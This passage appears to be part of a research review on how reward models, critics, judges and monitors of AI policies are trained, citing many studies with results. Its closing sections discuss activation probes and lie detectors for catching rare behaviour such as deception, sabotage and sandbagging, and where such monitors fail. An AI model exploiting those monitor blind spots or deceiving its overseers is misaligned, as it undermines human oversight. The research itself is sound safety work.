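Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the second problem can occur at any level of accuracy. PPO and related methods compare each response's score with the average score of the policy's current responses. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number per response, the gradient for each number equals the response's probability times the difference between its score and that average.

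Suppose a policy almost always writes summary B or summary C of a news article, and two reward models score its summaries as follows:

| Summary | How often the policy writes it | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 49% | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| C | 49% | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| D (worst) | 1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both reward models rank every pair correctly, use the full range from 0 to 1, and have an average score of 0.50. Model 1 pushes the policy towards B with a strength of 0.49 × 0.40 = 0.196, and model 2 with a strength of 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049, which is 40 times weaker.

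The *reward variance* captures this difference. It is the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score, with each response counted as often as the policy writes it. Here it is 0.162 for model 1 and 0.005 for model 2. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

This holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own score. Low variance makes the first steps small, and the proof shows that it also keeps them from growing quickly later. A variance 32 times smaller raises the formula's minimum delay about threefold, but the actual delay can be much longer.

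A policy that instead writes A and D 49% of the time each would learn equally well from both reward models, because both separate those two summaries perfectly. How well a reward model trains a policy therefore depends on the policy, and no benchmark with a fixed set of responses can measure it. Telling near-ties apart also matters more as a policy improves, because it stops writing bad responses and the ones it still writes are closer in quality. A reward model that can't distinguish between them can't improve the policy any further.

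To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a strong existing reward model in place of human preferences. They trained five new reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using pairs of responses labelled by the existing model. For some prompts the pairs came from the policy itself, and for the rest they were the usual UltraFeedback pairs, written by other models.

| Share of prompts with the policy's own pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
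|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

More on-policy data raised both the variance and the accuracy on the policy's own responses. Making half of the pairs on-policy achieved about three-quarters of the improvement on both measures and reduced accuracy on other models' responses by less than half a point, whereas using only on-policy pairs reduced it by 13 points. A policy's responses change during training, so that wider accuracy is probably worth keeping.

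After one pass of reinforcement learning, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise better, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, but that figure depends heavily on one artificial reward model, which the team built to rank everything correctly while keeping the scores close together. True reward rose more slowly with this model than with the less accurate ones. Even training directly on the scores of the model standing in for true reward was slower at first than training on a learned copy of them.

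High variance doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a policy well either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the worst benchmark score produced the highest variance for every policy. Its own scores rose fastest during training, but the true reward didn't. In long runs, learned reward models also reached their limit sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell after that. This problem was worst with models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's responses.

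Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the reward model's scores, not on the size of the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. The Llama-based reward models ranked the policy's responses well but trained it badly, which would fit this account if their scores for those responses were close together.

### Updating the evaluator along with the policy

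An evaluator that has to distinguish between its policy's current responses needs new data whenever the policy changes. Meta collected new human comparisons in each round for Llama 3, and some developers retrain critics alongside their policies. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, tried to do without new labels.

One team divided about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into three parts. For the first part, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each prompt, an existing reward model scored them, and the team trained the policy on the resulting pairs with DPO. For the second part, the policy from before this training and the new one both answered each prompt, and the team trained the reward model to prefer the new policy's answer. They discarded pairs in which the current reward model clearly favoured the old policy's answer. For the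 third part, the updated reward model scored the new policy's responses for another round of DPO.

The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model reached only 47.2%, even though they used all three parts of the data to train the policy. The reward model also improved, from 84.7 to 87.0 on the original RewardBench, and the improvement carried over to a policy from a different family. Mistral-7B reached a win rate of 46.8% when trained with the improved reward model, compared with 42.0% with the original one.

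The full method trains the reward model on a mixture of pairs of the policy's first-round responses, labelled by the original reward model, and pairs comparing responses from the old and new policies. Using only the first kind lowered the final policy's score by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, while the reward model's benchmark accuracy barely changed. Using only the second kind lowered the policy's scores less but made the reward model slightly less accurate on the benchmark. Shi and colleagues suggest that the first kind preserves what the reward model had already learned, while the second adapts it to the policy's changed responses.

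The labels can explain the difference between the two kinds of pair, because a reward model that trains on its own rankings gets no new information. Both kinds contain the policy's own responses, so overlap alone can't account for the difference.

The rule that the new policy's answer is better adds some information, but it isn't independent either, because the new policy was trained to score well on the old reward model. If that reward model overrates long answers, the new policy will write longer ones, and the next reward model will be trained on thousands of pairs in which the longer answer wins. The new policy also wrote the winner in every pair, so authorship predicts the label. Answers on AlpacaEval 2 grew 12% longer between the two policy updates, but the win rates correct for length and come from a GPT-4 model that had no part in the training. The method clearly worked for the rounds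 the team ran, though they warn that it may over-optimise if it continues without limit.

### Judges that have never seen the policy's writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* gives an example of what can happen when an evaluator isn't trained on the policy's outputs. Its judges, which had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, were trained only on human-written stories but labelled stories written by the policy. Some were trained to imitate correct verdicts and gave only a verdict, while others were trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned before answering.

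The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges on held-out human stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from a fixed 32-billion-parameter reference judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy when it was partway through its own training, at 79.2% accuracy, than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

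Accuracy on human stories was evidently a poor predictor of accuracy on the policy's stories. None of the study's judges were trained on the policy's stories, so we can't tell whether such training would have closed the gap. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, not only in whether they reasoned.

The main result may also depend partly on what the reference judge has in common with the judges it was meant to assess. It belongs to the same Qwen 3 family, supplied the labels they all trained on, and itself gives only verdicts. It may therefore share the verdict-only judges' preferences for features unrelated to good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained by a verdict-only judge began with the same line, and the reference judge still rated that policy highly. When a larger Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings, it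 preferred the verdict-only side in 42, close to half.

### Errors that two models share

The argument for keeping the data apart is that an evaluator misses the errors it shares with the policy. Suppose a policy and an evaluator each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the evaluator disagrees with 90% of the policy's wrong answers. If the evaluator shares half of the policy's errors, it disagrees with only 50%. If they fail on exactly the same questions, it disagrees with none. The evaluator's accuracy is 90% in all three cases, so a test that measures only its accuracy can't distinguish between them.

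*Great Models Think Alike* (2025) measures how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. It found that language-model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for those models' capability. It also found that models' mistakes have become more alike as models have become more capable. This suggests that choosing a strong evaluator from another company provides less independence from the policy than it used to.

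Models can come to resemble each other through their training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examined the common practice of training a small model on a large model's answers. When the large model, a descendant of it or another model from its family then acts as judge, it tends to favour the small model. A developer who uses one model both to write training data and to check the results would see progress that another judge might not confirm. A similar problem arises when a data filter and a monitor miss the same problems.

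### Tests for favouritism

Reward models show a mild form of the same bias. *RewardBench 2* compared how reward models built from different starting models ranked responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models that shared a starting model ranked responses from that model or its relatives slightly higher than the other reward models did. They all ranked the same responses, so differences in quality can't explain this. Training data also had an effect. Reward models trained on the Tülu pairs ranked Tülu's responses higher than those trained on the Skywork pairs did. The starting model still had an effect within each dataset.

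In the team's PPO experiments, policies nevertheless scored highest when trained with reward models related to them, on benchmarks that the reward models did not influence. A slight bias toward the policy's style evidently did less harm than a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. But the team couldn't tell from those benchmarks whether related reward models overlooked faults that went untested.

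In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for favouritism in a specialised setting and did not find it. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, one Granite and one Qwen, to coach dental hygiene students, using up to 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. Five judges then scored the models' answers to 200 new scenarios for correctness, safety and five other qualities. Three of the judges were a Granite model, a Qwen model and a newer Claude model. The other two, Gemma and GPT, were not related to either fine-tuned model or to the model that wrote the training data.

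If judges favour their own family, the Qwen judge should rate the Qwen student more generously than Gemma does, and the Granite judge should do the same for the Granite student. Of 14 such comparisons, five favoured the judge's own family, but none of those five differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The one clear difference was in the opposite direction, with the Qwen judge rating the Granite student's correctness higher, relative to the Qwen student's, than Gemma did.

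The test for training data assumed that if Claude favours models that learned from its answers, the scores it gives both students should rise relative to GPT's as the number of training examples grows. This did not happen for both students on any of the seven qualities. For correctness, scored from 0 to 1, Claude's scores relative to GPT's rose by 0.109 for the Qwen student and fell by 0.053 for the Granite student.

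This is weaker evidence against *Preference Leakage* than it might seem. Every student in the study learned only from Claude's answers. A thousand examples, repeated three times, may be enough for a student to absorb Claude's style, and further examples would then give a biased judge nothing more to reward. The judges also scored each answer alone, on a five-level scale. A slight bias may not show up in those scores when most answers get the top mark, but may still decide a direct comparison between two similar answers. DeShong and colleagues trained each model once and had no expert grades, and they present their results as preliminary. For the Qwen judge's scores on following instructions, the range of plausible values still included a bias of 0.08 towards its own family.

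Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect of a different kind in *RankJudge*. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about a reference document and plant a single flaw in one turn of one conversation. A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Among 21 judges, GPT-5.5 came second and Claude Opus 4.7 eleventh. When Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, while the other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. The second set had only 107 usable pairs, and nobody had checked it by hand.

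Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but a more plausible explanation is that a model finds it easier to spot and classify the kind of flaw it would plant itself. A simple liking for its own text can't explain the result, because the same model wrote both conversations in each pair. Overlap therefore seems to help an evaluator find flaws that the policy planted deliberately and knew to be flaws. It is less likely to help with mistakes the policy makes because it believes something false, since a close relative is likely to believe it too. The practical danger for developers is that an evaluator trained or tested on errors written by models in its own family will seem better at finding errors than it is.

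### Sharing responses but not labels

The arguments for overlap and for separation are mostly about different parts of the data. Overlap matters for the prompts and responses, which the evaluator has to score accurately and with enough variation. The evaluator's judgments of those responses come from its labels and the model it was trained from, and the case for separation is about these. A developer could therefore train the evaluator on the policy's responses to the kind of prompts the policy gets, and take the labels from a source that neither model has influenced.

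The benefit of independent data depends on the evaluator's job. With PPO, a policy learns about people's preferences only through the reward model, so it will learn any systematic error in the reward model's labels, even if the two models are trained on different prompts or responses. The best a developer can do at this stage is to use labels that don't derive from the reward model's own outputs, unlike those in Mutual-Taught, which ultimately do. By contrast, an evaluator that checks the finished policy can learn from labels that played no part in the policy's training, and its value as a check depends on that.

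The experiments on reward variance come closest to testing this arrangement for training. The reward models were trained on the policy's responses, which a separate scorer labelled. This made the reward models more effective for training the policy. But the same scorer also measured the final result, so a bias in its labels would have gone unnoticed. The Tülu preference data similarly include some responses from the policy, with labels from GPT-4o. Reward models trained on these data did well on outside benchmarks.

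The reward model and the policy don't seem to need different prompts. Razin and colleagues gave them different prompts from one collection. Shi and colleagues trained the reward model partly on prompts that the policy had already trained on, and *RewardBench 2* reused the reward model's prompts for PPO. The policies improved with both separate and shared prompts, although no one compared the two directly.

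In the PPO experiments, the reward model had to start from a model in the policy's own lineage to train it well, but a shared lineage probably also leads to shared errors. Developers could address this conflict by using two evaluators, one from the policy's lineage to train it and one from a different lineage to check it or choose among its responses. The Llama-based reward models were poor at training the policy but the best at choosing among responses, which suggests that little would be lost by splitting the roles. Using two evaluators takes more resources, and it works only if the second is actually independent of the policy.

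A labeller from a different developer may still share the policy's errors, because language models learn from much of the same text and often from one another's output. Human labellers don't inherit a model's errors, but the same fluent mistakes can fool them. A developer can measure the problem on questions where software or experts can establish the right answer. The developer collects wrong answers from the policy and equally subtle ones from unrelated models, then counts how many of each the proposed labeller accepts. If it accepts 20% of the policy's errors and 10% of the others, it shares some of the policy's blind spots. About 300 answers of each sort are enough to detect a difference of that size.

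None of these studies varied the responses and the labels separately. Doing so would take four reward models, one for each combination of response source (the policy or other models) and label source (the policy's own family or people). Each would then train a separate copy of the same policy, and experts who had no part in the labelling would grade the results.

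## Training critics on a policy's mistakes

A reward model needs only a label for each pair of responses, but a critic has to learn to explain what is wrong with a response. Good explanations are expensive to write and hard to check, so developers often have a language model write them. The main decision in building a critic's data is which mistakes the explanations should cover.

A training example usually contains a problem, an attempted solution and a critique. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses critiques that comment on each step, judge the whole solution, identify the first wrong step and end with a correction. The critic takes the problem and the attempt as input and learns to write the critique.

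Suppose a shop takes 20% off a $100 coat and then another 10% off the reduced price, so the coat costs $72. One attempted solution adds the two discounts and gets $70. Another applies the discounts correctly but miscalculates 80 × 0.9 as 74. A critic of the first attempt has to explain why the percentages can't be added, while a critic of the second only has to redo a multiplication. A critic trained on thousands of arithmetic errors like the second may learn nothing about reasoning errors like the first.

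Simple errors are tempting training data because they are easy to insert. A developer who adds an error to a correct solution knows where it is, but someone has to find a real mistake before anyone can explain it. OpenAI had people insert bugs into code to train CriticGPT, a critic for programmers.

### Planted bugs and real mistakes

Tang and colleagues compared planted and real mistakes while building a critic named SCRIT. They collected solutions to maths problems from seven models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model, then wrote critiques of them and trained on its own critiques. The team tried three ways of writing the critiques, using the same problems and solutions:

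- In the direct method, Qwen saw only the problem and the solution. It often approved wrong solutions.
- In the planted-bug method, Qwen inserted an error into a correct solution and then criticised the result.
- In the contrastive method, Qwen first studied a correct solution by another model and noted the key ideas, then criticised the attempt. The training examples leave out this reference solution, so the finished critic works without one.

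The first measure below is how often the critic's correction reaches the right answer. The second is an F1 score that combines how often the critic locates the first error and how often it recognises flawless solutions. The trained critics learned from up to 170,000 examples.

| Critiques used for training | Right corrections | Finding errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 37.8% |
| Direct | 55.1% | 38.7% |
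| Planted bugs | 49.0% | Unstable |
| Contrastive | 58.3% | 45.1% |

On the first measure, the critic did worse after training on planted bugs than with no training. When Tang and colleagues read the planted bugs, they found them simple and repetitive, mostly basic arithmetic errors and mixed-up variables. Lack of information can't explain the result, because Qwen had access to the correct solution and its own changes. People might plant better bugs, but the team didn't test that.

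SCRIT improved most on deliberately wrong solutions, where correct corrections rose by 10.3 points, compared with only 1.2 points on Qwen's own solutions. Many of Qwen's solutions were already right, which limits the possible gain, but OpenAI's o1-mini still did 4.1 points better on them than the untrained Qwen. A critic that starts from the policy's own weights may share too many of its blind spots to find the remaining errors.

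With 10,000 examples, taking all the solutions from one model instead of seven hardly mattered, changing either measure by at most a point. Restricting the problems to two sources lowered both measures by 1.4 points. When one model writes all the good responses, a reward model can learn the dangerous shortcut of judging a response by which model wrote it, but here each model supplied both right and wrong solutions.

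Training on planted errors can fail to teach a model to correct itself, even when those errors closely resemble real ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models of about a billion parameters to detect and fix errors in their own working. They studied models' errors in four-digit multiplication and wrote a program to insert similar ones. When the program generated 10,000 errors for a given step, at least one matched the model's real error exactly in more than 95% of cases. Yet Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of real errors but corrected only 40%, and it sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated it.

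Wu and colleagues think the difference comes from the context in which errors appear. Their program put errors in random places, while a real error occurs where the model assigns a high probability to the wrong answer. This makes self-correction an especially hard test, because the model checking for the error is nearly the same as the one that made it. A critic from another model family might do better with the same planted errors.

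Real errors from a single policy can be enough to train a critic that generalizes. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to spot answers that misquote a table or skip part of it. The training answers all came from one model, Qwen3-8B, and one set of questions. Training raised the critic's average F1 score by 8.65 points to 78.2%, and its performance also improved on unfamiliar data.

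In the same study, 47% of the Qwen3-8B answers that contained such an error still reached the right final answer. Methods that train critics on maths usually label a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, so they would teach a critic to approve these answers despite their errors.

### Rewarding a critique by the revision it produces

Developers mostly use critics to help a policy revise its work, but a critic can give accurate verdicts without improving the revisions. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a stronger model's critiques of maths solutions, then tested it on problems from AIME 2025, a hard competition. Training raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the policy scored 15.0% after revising with its critiques, compared with 14.4% without any critique. The policy got about 86% of its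 solutions wrong, so a critic that rejected every solution would have been correct more often than the trained one.

*RefCritic* then uses reinforcement learning with a reward that has two parts:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) + λ × (share of revisions that are right)

The second part of the reward counts only when the critic correctly rejects a wrong solution. The policy then writes eight revisions using the critique. If three are right and λ is 1, the critique gets 1 + 3/8 = 1.375. Setting λ to 0 rewards only the verdict, which takes much less compute because the policy doesn't write any revisions.

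The next table gives the policy's accuracy after one round of critique and revision. The last two rows use equal amounts of training.

| Critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Verdict reward, for longer | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

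Rewarding revisions helped on all three tests, but about four-fifths of the total gain over imitation came from rewarding correct verdicts. With a stronger base model, adding the revision reward raised the AIME 2025 score by 1.2 points and slightly lowered the other two scores.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, explain why the revision reward isn't enough on its own to train a critic. They kept the policy fixed and tried several rewards that depended only on its answers before and after the critique. When they rewarded any correct final answer, the critic became too cautious and encouraged the policy to keep its answers. When they gave a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, the critic became too aggressive and led the policy to change right answers to wrong ones.

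The second reward encourages this. Suppose, for example, that the critic thinks an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, and that an objection would fix half of the wrong answers and spoil half of the right ones. Objecting gains 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15 and loses 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.07, so it raises the critic's expected reward by 0.08 even though it fixes 15 answers in 100 and spoils 35.

*Critique-RL* first trains the critic to judge whether answers are correct. A second stage rewards the critic when the policy's revision is correct, with a smaller reward for correct verdicts and a KL penalty to keep its judgement from deteriorating. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter policy scored 36.9% without a critic, 44.2% with a critic trained by imitation and 48.6% with the full method. The share of the critic's verdicts that were correct rose from 66.5% to 82.8%.

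The first stage alone reached 45.9% and the second stage alone 47.6%. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, the first stage did better, with 54.7% against 53.9%. Xi and colleagues thus find, as *RefCritic* does, that the revision reward is useful but not clearly more useful than a reward for judging correctly.

Both methods tie the critic's data to one policy, which supplies the mistakes and, through its revisions, part of the reward. The critic can still be useful with other policies. *RefCritic* used a 14-billion-parameter critic to discard bad solutions by QwQ, a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, before a majority vote over 32 samples. This raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 1.5 points over an ordinary vote, while using QwQ to criticize its own solutions added only about 0.4. The test used only the critic's verdicts, so whether its written advice would suit another policy remains open.

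A further problem is that a policy's mistakes change as it learns. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trained agents in four simulated environments and compared a critic trained alongside the policy with a fixed one. The fixed critic led to worse final performance in all four. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the fixed critic did well at first but later fell behind. This is consistent with the policy's remaining errors becoming subtler than those the critic had learned to diagnose.

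*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) alternates between training a critic and training a policy, much as Mutual-Taught does with a reward model and a policy. Each round trains the critic on how well the current policy revises its work. The updated critic then guides new revisions, and selected revisions become DPO pairs for training the policy. The same process generates data for both models, but each learns something different from it.

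### When judging data also improve the policy

The case for separate data weakens if examples made for an evaluator also produce a good policy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report such a result in *LLaVA-Critic-R1* for a model that answers questions about images. They trained it on about 40,000 judging examples, each with an image, a question, two responses and a label for the better one. Their model is strictly a judge, since it learns to pick a response and not to write a critique for someone else.

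They trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B with GRPO to reason about the two responses and then choose one. A correct choice earned 90% of the reward, and following the required format earned the other 10%. Nothing in the data showed the model how to answer the questions itself, but it became better at that too. Its average score rose from 54.3 to 57.4, a reported relative gain of 5.7%, though that average includes two benchmarks that test judging.

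The table below separates those two from the 22 benchmarks that test other skills. The "ordinary questions" are 70,000 maths, image and chart questions with known answers.

| Training | Other skills | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 61.3 |
| None, but told to reason before answering | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding format only | 54.0 | 62.6 |
| Imitation of GPT's reasoning about the same pairs | 52.8 | 62.0 |
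| Reinforcement learning on judging | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on ordinary questions | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Both kinds of data mixed | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| Judging first, then ordinary questions | 56.5 | 62.9 |
| Ordinary questions first, then judging | 57.5 | 64.9 |

Training on judging data improved the model's other skills almost as much as training on a larger set of ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues also found improvements with two base models other than Qwen. They attribute the gains to a firmer habit of reasoning before answering and to better perception, since choosing between two descriptions of an image requires checking both against the image.

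The controls suggest that neither the data nor reinforcement learning is enough alone. Training the model to imitate written judgements of the same pairs slightly lowered its other scores. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format added 0.6 points, a fifth of the full gain, so most of the benefit seems to depend on rewarding correct choices.

However, that second control is weaker than it looks, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and learning stops once they all follow the format and earn equal rewards. A better control would keep the judging task but shuffle the labels, so that rewards still differed but carried no information about which response was better. Since ordinary questions worked about as well, the cause may be practice on any visual task with a checkable answer, including judging.

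The benefit also runs mainly from judging data to the policy. Training on ordinary questions lowered the judging score from 61.3 to 57.2. Mixing the two datasets produced a weaker policy than either dataset alone and a weaker judge than the judging data alone. The best policy came from training on ordinary questions first and judging second, but it scored 3.2 points lower on judging than the model trained only to judge. These results favour reusing an evaluator's data for the policy, but give less support to training one model on both datasets at once.

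In some cases, a model that both answers and judges does clearly better when it checks its own work. On MathVision, a set of visual maths problems, the trained model scored 30.6% with one answer and 44.1% when it chose among 128 of its own. Choosing the most common answer gave 32.9%, and letting the untrained Qwen choose gave 34.7%. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the model with an equally good judge from another family, so the accuracy lost to any shared blind spots is unknown.

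### Dividing one stream of outputs

*TraceForge* (Wang, October 2026) splits a policy's outputs between the policy and its critic according to which of them made the mistake. Developers often train a small model on a stronger model's answers and reasoning, but several companies now hide the reasoning. *TraceForge* therefore trains a policy, called the generator, to take a question and a finished answer and write reasoning that leads to that answer, in the style of the Qwen family of models. The critic estimates whether a reasoning trace came from Qwen or from the generator, and doesn't check the reasoning for errors.

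Both models start with supervised training. The generator learns from 10,000 real conversations, and the critic from 10,000 pairs of one real and one generated trace. Wang stops training the critic on a pair once it gives the real trace a probability at least 0.2 higher than the generated one, which keeps it from becoming too confident. Five rounds of joint training follow. In each, the generator writes 5,000 traces and the critic compares them with the real ones:

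- If a generated trace fools the critic, it becomes training data for the critic.
- If the critic recognises it as generated, it becomes part of a preference pair that trains the generator with a method similar to DPO.

Each trace therefore goes to whichever model, critic or generator, can learn more from it. With the usual logistic loss, a generated trace that the critic rates as 80% likely to be real would change the critic eight times as strongly as one it rates as 10% likely. The critic would learn little from the second trace, but the generator can learn to avoid the recognisable fault in it.

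This is close to the division proposed in the argument for separate data. The evaluator gets the traces that fool the critic, which are near-ties with real ones, and the policy gets the traces that the critic catches, which are clear contrasts. The near-ties also have perfectly reliable labels, because Wang knows which traces the generator wrote. Human preference labels lack that certainty, so the scheme may work less well with them.

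An independent judge, GPT-6.1-SOL, rated how likely the traces were to be real. The generator's traces averaged 0.54 before joint training and 0.68 after it, compared with 0.66 for real traces. When the critic picked the best of four generated traces, the average reached 0.82. Scoring so far above real traces suggests that the critic and the judge give higher scores to some of the same features, and that selection exaggerates those features.

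Wang also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 5,000 coding examples with answers from Claude Fable 5. When trained on generated traces instead of Fable's own, the model finished 3.7 points higher on one coding benchmark and 7.1 points higher on another. Each result comes from a single training run, and the score of the model trained on Fable's traces fell from 66% to 34% during training before returning to 65%, so the smaller difference could easily be chance. Wang didn't test a version in which both models trained on every trace, so we don't know whether dividing the traces between them helped.

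### Critics smaller than the policy

Wang first tried a critic smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred training steps, the critic learned shortcuts that separated real traces from generated ones. It did well on held-out pairs but gave the generator nothing useful to learn. Wang concluded that a smaller model can't judge a larger one and made the critic at least as large as the generator.

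That conclusion is too broad. In the earlier experiments on summaries, a small reward model chose among a larger policy's responses about as well as a large one did. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) also got useful criticism from small models in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. When a 14-billion-parameter model revised its answers using criticism from a 3.8-billion-parameter model, its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. Some of that gain may come from having a second attempt, because the study did not test the larger model revising without a critique.

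They then trained the larger model to answer as it would with the critique, but without being given it. One copy of the model receives the critique and produces probabilities for each next word, and another copy learns to match those probabilities without the critique. Before each pass through the data, the current policy writes new answers and the small critic critiques them. The policy's average IFEval score rose to a peak of 68.7% without critiques at test time. On science questions, a 4-billion-parameter policy with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic improved from 38.2% to 42.7%, but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. That experiment had only 129 training questions.

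The small critics had an easier task than the one in *TraceForge*, because they only had to suggest a useful direction, which the larger model could follow using its own knowledge. Jin and colleagues also discarded every critique that was irrelevant or didn't lead to a correct revision, whereas nothing filtered the errors of Wang's critic out of the generator's training. But such a filter can't protect a policy from a weak critic on tasks where nobody can check whether a revision is correct.

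## Training monitors for behaviour that is rare

A critic can learn from a policy's common mistakes, but a monitor often has to catch behaviour that a good policy seldom shows, such as lying to a user or secretly sabotaging a task. The monitor's developer therefore has plenty of normal examples and few or no bad ones. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which makes it hard even to test a detector.

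Developers therefore produce the bad examples themselves. They can instruct the policy to misbehave or give it an incentive to, train a copy of it to misbehave, or have another model write the examples. Examples made in any of these ways may differ from the behaviour the monitor will have to recognise.

Rarity also means that even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), the best monitor that needed little compute caught 43% of high-stakes conversations while flagging 1% of the others. If one conversation in 10,000 were bad, a monitor with the same rates would flag 43 of the 100 bad ones in a million, along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 230 would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using such monitors as a first filter,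 with a model that uses more compute checking what they flag.

### Activation probes

The cheap monitor in that study was an *activation probe*, a small classifier that works from a language model's internal activity instead of its text. At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A simple probe takes the activations x from one middle layer, computes a weighted sum for each token and averages the results:

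score = σ(average over tokens of w · x, plus b)

The developer leaves the language model unchanged and trains only the weights w and the constant b, using examples labelled good or bad. The policy computes its activations anyway, so running the probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as accurately as a language model does, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has used this work to deploy probes in Gemini.

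Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes normally learn from single labelled examples rather than pairs, so for a monitor, the equivalent of a near-tie is a harmless example that closely resembles a harmful one.

### Whether the source of the bad examples matters

*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch, Dower and colleagues, 2026) compared probes for eight behaviours. The probes were trained on responses in which the policy showed the behaviour naturally, was given an incentive to show it or was prompted to, and on responses from other models. How much the source mattered varied greatly between behaviours. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), it mattered most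 for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response and less for those visible in the wording.

Kirch and colleagues predict that probes trained on off-policy data may fail to detect deception and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in real use. They lacked natural examples of these behaviours, so they based the prediction on tests where the policy had an incentive to misbehave. For other behaviours, probes that did well on such tests also tended to do well on natural examples. Training on a different domain (subject matter and type of task) reduced probes' performance more than training on responses from a different source. A developer without natural examples is therefore better off using another model's responses from the right domain than the policy's own responses from the wrong one.

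Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found that a mismatch between a probe's training and test data, in either source or domain, causes false alarms. They trained lie-detection probes on either off-policy answers, which came from people and other models, or answers elicited from the policy itself. They set each probe's threshold to catch a fixed share of lies, so a less accurate probe had to flag more truthful answers. Probes trained on off-policy answers raised the fewest false alarms when tested on off-policy answers and the most when tested on the policy's own. In the latter case, at the strictest settings and with an 8-billion-parameter policy, they flagged more than half of the truthful answers.

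With a 70-billion-parameter policy, training the probe on the policy's own answers kept false alarms low, provided it had to catch no more than 90% of lies. For this policy, training on-policy and testing off-policy was nearly as harmful as the reverse. The benefit therefore comes from training on answers that resemble the ones the probe will see, rather than from on-policy data as such. Probes trained on a different set of questions also raised more false alarms. For policies from the Qwen family, they flagged over 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies.

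### Instructed, spontaneous and trained-in lies

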